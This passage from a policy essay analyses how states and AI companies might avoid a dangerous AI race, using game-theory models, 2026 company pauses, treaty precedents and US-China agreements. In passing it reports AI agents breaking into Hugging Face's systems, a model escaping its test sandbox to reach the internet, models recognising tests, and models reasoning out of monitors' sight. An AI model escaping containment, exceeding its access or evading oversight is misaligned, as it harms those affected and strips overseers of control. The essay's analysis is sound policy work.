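| 30 points | 0 | −15 | −55 | −60 |

At 10 points, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. If the rival holds back, a state that races gains 5 instead of 0, and if the rival races, it loses 20 instead of 35. Both states therefore race and lose 20 each, though they could both have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't solve it, because each state would still gain by breaking its promise. Barrett (1999) observes that without a central authority, states lose the collective good if they play such a game only once. If they play repeatedly, each can punish the other's racing by racing in the next round, but a decisive lead in AI or a catastrophe could prevent a next round.

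At 20 points, a lone racer loses 5, so a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because −40 is better than −45. This is an assurance game, in which neither state wants to cheat but each fears that the other will. With these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. A credible way of checking on each other might therefore be enough to keep both from racing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need a penalty for cheating.

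If racing adds 30 points of danger, a state does better to hold back whatever its rival does. This is true whenever the added danger is above 25 points, because joining a rival's race then adds more danger than the state would lose by falling behind. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at 15 points, where the danger a lone racer creates for itself equals what it gains from its lead.

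The states' problem therefore depends on how large they believe the risk is, whether or not they are right, and two governments may have different estimates. Suppose one puts the added risk at 30 points and its rival puts it at 10. The first holds back and the rival races, so the first expects to lose 55 and the rival expects to gain 5. If the rival instead put the risk at 20 points and knew the first government's estimate, it would hold back too. Persuading just one government that the danger is very high can therefore help, but only if the other is already worried enough to follow.

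The loss from falling behind also matters, and governments may overestimate it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6–7 months behind American ones, but would be 13–14 months behind if they could not build on American work. They learn from the outputs of American models, reuse efficiency gains proven in American laboratories, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If the Americans slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so limits on American computing power would probably shrink the lead but not eliminate it. If the loss from falling behind in the game were 10 instead of 25, restraint would be the better choice at 20 points of risk, whatever the rival did. At 10 points, a state would still be tempted to race against a rival that held back, because it would still gain 5.

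### A race with many teams

In the two-state game, each state can only race or hold back, but developers can also decide how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for any number of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

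A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose that n teams all choose the same safety and one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the difference between its own success and a rival's is e, and the winner's AI works only with probability s. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case it has made a disaster more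 likely. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because when skill matters more, a team gains less by cutting corners.

In another case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and weak teams cut safety to make up for their weakness. If every capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, which measures the enmity between them. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival, with e at 1, chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If the leader took more care, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

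When μ is 1, the largest possible lead in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution, and the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

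Ignorance is the safest condition in every column, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Danger doesn't always increase as teams learn more about each other, although they say in their summary that it does. When enmity is 0.5, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger either. When teams know only their own capability, only weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

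The percentages don't measure the actual danger from AI, because the model leaves out too much. In the model, the race has a single finish line, only the winner can cause a disaster, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and safety work never improves a product. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some of these simplifications and suggest refinements, such as uncertain information about capability or teams that adjust their safety step by step. The Hugging Face break-in in summer 2026 exposed a further weakness, since OpenAI's agents did damage during testing, before anyone had won the race. The model also treats teams' capabilities as independent, but Chinese developers tend to follow American ones.

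In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a small lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They find that teams take more risks when they learn they are evenly matched, while a team that learns it is far ahead can be more careful. Inspections under an agreement between governments could have either effect, because inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping its word may also learn how close the race is.

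### What the companies did in 2026

Under these models, a company in a close race has little reason to slow down by itself, but two leading companies did so in 2026.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. Help Net Security reports that tighter security had made OpenAI's research considerably slower and more expensive. Garattoni reports in *OpenAI decide pausar o desenvolvimento de novas IAs* that a model got out of its isolated test environment on 20 September and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and using its most advanced models until 1 October, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training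 of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. The delay did not follow an incident. Amodei called it substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects. Smaller-scale research continues and makes up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a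 "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

If a company delays a big training run by six weeks, the world probably gains very little extra time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate that such a delay would postpone those capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks their model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small largely because researchers can keep looking for better methods while the training run waits.

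Measures that slow the research itself seem to work better. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up while progress accelerated. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would gain about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They explain that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a measure with a larger estimated effect, a limit on the share of computing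 power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap would postpone an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, before its shares began trading in November. The blogger accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk, and so believes the schedule really did change, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products in September and November. The company's shares rose almost 16% on the day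 of the announcement, but a major stock index added the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors welcomed the announcement.

Companies may also benefit privately from restraint, as one would expect from Olson's theory. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it can counteract the pressure to cut corners. It probably can for practices that are visible and take little effort, such as publishing a risk report. It is less likely to persuade a company to give up the lead, and Amodei concedes that his strategy works best for a company in front, even though being in front speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,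 objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices. The race was also getting faster. Outside researchers estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The companies' statements fit an assurance game. In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, but said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part, as Scientific American reported. In September Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). After OpenAI's pauses, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according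 to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They also said that such decisions are hard to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say all of this too. A company that promises to slow down if every rival does so gives up nothing if at least one rival is sure to refuse, and the TechTrenches blogger dismissed Anthropic's offer in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The pauses are better evidence than the promises, because the companies made a sacrifice before anyone else had agreed to anything. They show that companies will give up some time for safety, especially after an embarrassing incident. But the pauses were short, and nobody has yet tested whether a company would give up its lead.

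OpenAI now publishes a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, to give the industry a common way to track progress. In the race model, publishing this record could make things worse, since companies take more risks when they learn they are nearly level. It could help in an assurance game, because companies could more easily agree on limits and see who is exceeding them. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the companies agree on limits soon after they start comparing results.

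### Whether self-interest is enough

Some people think fear of a shared disaster will bring the great powers together without any sense of duty. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe and that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. He points out that states with very different world views have worked together on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear weapons.

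These precedents are mixed. The ozone layer is his best example, but chemical companies could develop substitutes for the gases that damaged it, and rich countries expected to gain more from fewer skin cancers than they would spend on the change. Few governments expect a similar net gain from slowing the AI race. Governments have agreed on climate targets, but global emissions have continued to rise. Fear of nuclear annihilation has helped keep the United States and Russia from attacking each other, but it didn't stop them from building tens of thousands of warheads, because each was also afraid of falling behind.

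Greminger is right about one part of the two-state game. If both governments believe that racing is dangerous enough, self-interest leads them to hold back, and at slightly lower levels of risk they need only trust each other. But they have to share that belief. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests that he values the lead highly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems for their own security. A government that thinks this way and believes the danger is small is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival thinks it is grave.

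Self-interest is more reliable when countries only need to coordinate, as drivers do when they all keep to the same side of the road. Barrett found that states generally struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but find it relatively easy to coordinate, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021). This may explain why Washington and Beijing did not agree on the AI race itself but took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which both could use without falling behind.

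Whether the United States needs China's cooperation depends partly on how long a slowdown has to last. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The two views are compatible if the United States can begin a slowdown alone but needs China's cooperation to complete it. Self-interest might then support a delay of some months, which would give Washington time to persuade Beijing.

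A government that pursued only its own interests would ignore the harm its racing does to other countries, even if it estimated that harm accurately. At 10 points of risk, a lone racer in the two-state game gains 5 while its rival loses 35. Every country outside the race also faces a 10-point higher chance of catastrophe and gains nothing from the lead. The racing government has a moral reason to count these losses, because the duty to prevent grave harm when the sacrifice is bearable extends to people in countries such as Kenya and Bolivia, who have no say in whether it races.

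## What would make an agreement hold, and what states have agreed

In the two-state game, governments that expect to gain by racing can't rely on each other's promises without checks and a penalty for cheating. The parties have to define what they are limiting before anyone can check it. Countries that would gain little from an agreement may want something in return for joining.

Campaigners often use older treaties as models. In *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023), published the same day as the Statement, the Future of Life Institute recommended agreements like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. It also recommended an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The table compares the two treaties with the Montreal Protocol, under which states have phased out chemicals that damage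 the ozone layer.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No nuclear weapons for members other than the five recognised nuclear powers | No biological weapons for anyone | Cuts in the production and use of listed chemicals |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | Nobody | Members report their own figures, and scientists measure the gases in the air |
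| Cost of cheating or staying out | Sanctions, if the Security Council agrees | A complaint to the Security Council | No trade in the chemicals with non-members |
| Reward for joining | Help with nuclear power and medicine | A promise of scientific exchange | Money for poorer members |
| Result | Nine countries have nuclear weapons today | The Soviet Union kept a vast secret programme | Production of most of the chemicals has almost ended |

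### Defining the limit

The negotiators in Montreal had the easiest task because they could name the chemicals and set a percentage cut from 1986 production. Biological weapons are harder to define because a laboratory can use the same germs to make a weapon or a vaccine. The convention prohibits germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, which leaves room to argue about what a laboratory is for. AI has the same problem, since one model can help both a doctor and a terrorist.

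The simplest limit for AI is on the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, and California adopted the same figure in a 2025 law after Trump revoked Biden's order. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than this, and many used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. States could lower the number as methods improve, but they would have to renegotiate it often, and a lower limit would restrict more harmless models.

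A capability threshold is tied more directly to the danger. States could, for example, ban further training of any model that can guide an untrained person through making a virus or do the work of an AI research team unaided. Such a rule depends on tests, which can prove that a model has an ability more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A developer may discover that a model has crossed the threshold only after building it, unless the agreement requires periodic tests during training.

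States could instead limit when companies release models. Such limits would be easy to check because everyone can see whether a product is on sale, but ChinaTalk points out that they wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratories. They also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

### Checking

The IAEA keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium, and treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. This accounting failed in Iraq in the 1980s, when the government let inspectors visit the sites it had declared while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and most states have accepted it.

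The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Boris Yeltsin admitted this only in 1992. The Future of Life Institute credits the convention with establishing strong norms, but those norms did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, from cheating. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets.

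The Montreal Protocol is easier to police because scientists can detect emissions of banned gases in the atmosphere without entering a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, although members had reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell.

Large AI projects are also partly visible from outside. Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that inspectors could count chips, because few companies make them, and find data centers from space, because the largest use as much power as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists has used free satellite images to map the construction of a data center in the United Arab Emirates. But inspectors can't tell from an image whether the chips inside are being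 used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Smugglers also already move many chips without any record.

The comparison with nuclear material also weakens over time. A bomb will always need kilograms of uranium or plutonium, but better methods keep reducing the computing power a given level of AI requires. Miotti concedes that the resources needed for superintelligence could within a few years become too small to monitor. He takes this as a reason to act quickly, but it also means a treaty based on counting chips would soon need another way to verify compliance.

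The remaining option is to inspect AI companies from within. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic would check the figures. According to UA.News, Amodei's November essay also proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of a dangerous one.

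Some of these rules depend on the purpose of the research, as the ban on biological weapons does. During the 14 days in which Anthropic will not use a new frontier model to improve the next one, it may still use the model for work on alignment, security and safety. TechTrenches objects that the company decides which work counts as alignment, security or safety. An evaluator could review those decisions, but research on how to control a model often also makes the model more useful.

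Inspections between rivals would be harder still. A Chinese inspector with an employee's access to OpenAI might learn how to build a better model, as might an American inspector at a developer in Hangzhou, whereas weighing plutonium doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better bomb. The two governments would probably accept only checks that reveal very little beyond whether a developer is keeping within the limit. Inspectors from a third country might help, though they too could pass on secrets.

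### The cost of cheating or staying out

Better inspection allows a smaller penalty to deter cheating. At the lowest level of risk in the two-state game, a state that raced alone gained 5. If inspectors caught only half of all cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 10 to deter it, but if they caught nine cases in ten, a penalty of 6 would be enough.

Under the Montreal Protocol, members stopped trading the listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries lost more trading partners as more countries joined. Chip-producing states could use their exports in the same way, and Miotti suggests export controls and sanctions against anyone outside the agreement who tries to build superintelligence. The EU can already restrict access to its market, and a company shut out of it would lose 450 million potential customers.

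These measures would work better against most countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. Each can veto sanctions in the Security Council, and few governments could afford to cut off trade with either. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and in November it limited Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Because China faces these controls whether or not it signs an agreement, threatening to impose them gives it no reason to sign.

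An offer to relax chip controls might help an agreement hold, but American negotiators kept the controls out of the talks in September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Such an offer may be losing value. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China wants to make its own chips and so has ordered few of those it is still allowed to buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

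The most realistic penalty between the two is that if one resumes racing, the other does too. This requires no court or Security Council vote. It works only if the other side discovers the cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead, so the faster AI progresses, the more frequent inspections would have to be.

### Something in return

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for power and medicine with countries that gave up trying to get a bomb. This exchange became the basis of the IAEA, and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman recommends a similar one for AI in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021). The Montreal Protocol offered poorer members more time to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India joined only after the others had agreed to create the fund.

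For AI, the obvious reward is cheap access to models, but that access could spread the capability. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country that receives a copy of a powerful model can keep it forever and remove its safeguards. Access over the internet avoids this because the supplier can cut it off, but that might also make a poor country hesitate to rely on it.

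The United States may not want to share much anyway. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", Trump told reporters after his September summit with Xi, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Montreal Protocol was easier in this respect too, because chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas there is no harmless substitute for being first to build a more powerful AI.

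### A ban, an agency or red lines

Miotti wants states to prohibit the development of superintelligence. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI that is vastly more capable than people, so no country has an interest in building it or letting others build it. In autumn 2025, people as far apart politically as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon called for a prohibition, and more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits.

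Amodei rejects a halt, and OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A more practical difficulty is deciding where a ban would begin. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and by the time a system clearly qualified, it would be too late to prohibit it. States would therefore have to prohibit some earlier step, such as training runs above a certain size or AI that improves itself without human supervision, and would again have to define a limit. The term is also ambiguous, because American official documents now use "super intelligence" to mean any AI.

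Miotti argues that a ban is feasible, noting that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Treaties may have helped, but so did fear of retaliation, and the nuclear powers kept their weapons. The nuclear record is better evidence that states can keep a dangerous technology to a small group of countries than that they can persuade those countries to give it up.

Chesterman proposes a more limited International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Industry standards would cover most risks, and the agency would help to enforce red lines, a few prohibitions that no state or company may break. His main candidates for these prohibitions are weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain. He leaves most enforcement to national governments because only they have the necessary powers.

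The nuclear precedent for such an agency took a long time to set up. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. That year the United States proposed that an international body own and run the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, and the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA opened in 1957, after both countries had hydrogen bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. AI companies release new models every few months, so with even a third of that delay, an agency's first rules could be obsolete before it had inspectors.

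Scientists have occasionally moved faster. In 1975 more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on how to contain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Many governments soon made the guidelines law or a condition of funding. Chesterman doubts that AI researchers could do the same, because nearly all of those biologists worked for public institutions and most of the leading ones could meet in one place. Frontier AI researchers mostly work for competing companies.

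Red lines are easier to agree on than a complete treaty, since governments can accept that AI must not launch nuclear weapons even if they disagree about everything else. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and others asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The weakness of red lines is that they are vague, so every government can promise to keep AI under human control because few people agree on when control has been lost.

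### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

The proposal that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November would let companies continue, but in stages. Laboratories would adopt a series of limits on AI capability and pass each one only after showing that they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to guess the next piece of a text. Loss is the logarithm of a measure called perplexity, and both fall as the model gets better. A perplexity of four means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

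According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, loss has remained a meaningful measure while models have mastered one test after another. Models with lower loss have also tended to be better at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own record of loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures but objected to relying on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and now contributes much of a model's ability. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index of general capability, and IT之家 reports the figures.

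| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects companies to find ways to game any single number that determines what they may build. A limit on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score by any means. Among Anthropic's recent models, those with more pretraining scored better on automated tests of alignment, though Kaplan cautions that those models may be better at recognising a test.

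Kaplan would combine general tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors inside each company, and a wait before a new model helps to build its successor. This combination is more accurate but harder to put in a treaty, because governments could argue about each part and its weight. Pachocki's proposal also allowed for other measurements besides loss, so the two companies disagree less about the principle than about how much to rely on a single number.

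Monitoring models well enough may be the harder requirement to meet. Kaplan concedes that models with better pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where people can read it. If so, each limit would be harder to pass safely than the last. A good brake should work this way, but companies would also have a growing incentive to claim that they had passed. A laboratory that breaks a limit it set for itself risks only embarrassment, so an outside body would have to judge whether the monitoring was good enough.

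### When companies agree among themselves

Competition law makes it risky for American companies to agree on such limits without the government. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to produce less, whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its rule against competitive bidding was justified because cheap work could be dangerous. Courts could also reject a safety defence from laboratories that agreed to postpone their next models.

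The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. In 2014 the American antitrust authorities said that companies could generally share information about computer attacks, and warnings about dangerous AI incidents are much the same. Courts also tend to be more lenient about common technical standards. A shared ceiling on capability, or a date before which nobody may train, looks more like a cartel's limit on production. A company can safely adopt a limit alone, as Pachocki proposed, but if several companies publicly invite one another to adopt the same limit and then do so, a court might infer an agreement.

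Governments can solve this in several ways. The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, although customers could still sue. Congress can create an exemption, which would need to be narrow so that the leading companies couldn't use it to keep out newcomers. Congress can also impose the limits itself, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal, and they may lobby for that law together. This is also the best solution for safety, because it covers the company that would have refused to join.

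### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have been discussing the danger since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The table lists what they have agreed since then at the summits and the UN, and between the United States and China.

| Agreement | Whom it covers | Does it bind? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | No | No |
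| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | No | Companies report on themselves |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No | No |
| UN scientific panel, appointed February 2026 | Advises all UN members | No | It assesses evidence but cannot inspect anyone |
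| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all UN members | No | No |
| Declaration on human control, September 2026 | 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway | No | No inspection system |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | A political promise, not a treaty | No public procedure |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | The United States and China | A political promise, not a treaty | No public procedure |

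At Bletchley, the United States and China both recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Neither government can easily say that nobody had warned it, which matters for the first premise of the argument for a shared duty. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

In Seoul the following May, leading companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was the most specific commitment of the series, but it came from companies rather than states, and each company chose its own threshold. Later summits focused less on risk, and more countries endorsed the declarations as the commitments in them became weaker. At the Paris meeting, called the AI Action Summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance,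 warned against excessive regulation. The New Delhi meeting was called the AI Impact Summit, and its declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

The Council of Europe's convention will bind the states that ratify it, but it sets no limit on how capable AI may become and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

### The United Nations in 2026

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts are meant to summarise the evidence without recommending policies, and to leave military uses aside. The United States voted against their appointment. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July. It cannot adopt binding rules, but it lets every country take part, including those that have no frontier companies of their own but can be harmed by companies elsewhere.

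Such bodies can still make an agreement easier to reach. The UN's climate panel has no power over anyone either, but the International Court of Justice relied on its reports in the climate opinion. If the AI panel reached a similar consensus, governments would find it harder to claim ignorance.

At the opening of the General Assembly on Monday 21 September, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in. Aguirre (2026) recounts the rest of the week in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which he leads. Also on Monday, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. On Tuesday the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, and the presidents of France and Finland asked for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday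 Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that countries should cooperate, test models to common standards and report incidents better.

Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted enforceable rules. He called on every country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous work, especially work on AI that improves itself. Most governments could start on licensing and liability without waiting for a treaty, but a halt would do little in a country without frontier developers.

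### Washington and Beijing

Two days after rejecting an international scheme, Trump received Xi at the White House, and they agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Americans had proposed it only the previous Sunday. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while the Chinese government called it a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two leaders also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

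The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped and began to disable Chinese power stations, Beijing might think it was an attack, and a quick call from Washington could explain the incident and help to stop it. But in mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that has to decide during an emergency whether an incident is serious enough to report may say nothing.

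Lee (2026), a law professor in Seoul, thinks that emergency measures of this kind may be the most that rivals can currently agree on, and that other countries could build on them. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, using surveys and interviews with experts. They found that cooperation is most feasible on reporting incidents, building poorer countries' expertise and agreeing on names for the risks, because none of these requires a state to reveal sensitive details.

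Neither Trump nor Xi offered to slow down. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi spoke instead of ensuring that AI "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year. ChinaTalk estimates the lead at about half that. If Trump is overestimating the lead, he will also overestimate what he would give up by making a deal.

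The two men met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the trip he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action. A 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi had covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is a red line in Chesterman's sense, but neither side can inspect the other's command systems. "Involved" could also mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button when a computer recommends it.

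Xi's official message in Shenzhen was that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. China's foreign and commerce ministries meanwhile objected to new rules on remote access to chips, which the United States had issued three days before the meeting. Xi's statement makes it harder for Washington to argue that China won't discuss the danger, but it doesn't commit China to any limits or inspections. Trump has also shifted slightly toward regulation, telling Fox News that both leaders want it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

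### Waiting for a crisis

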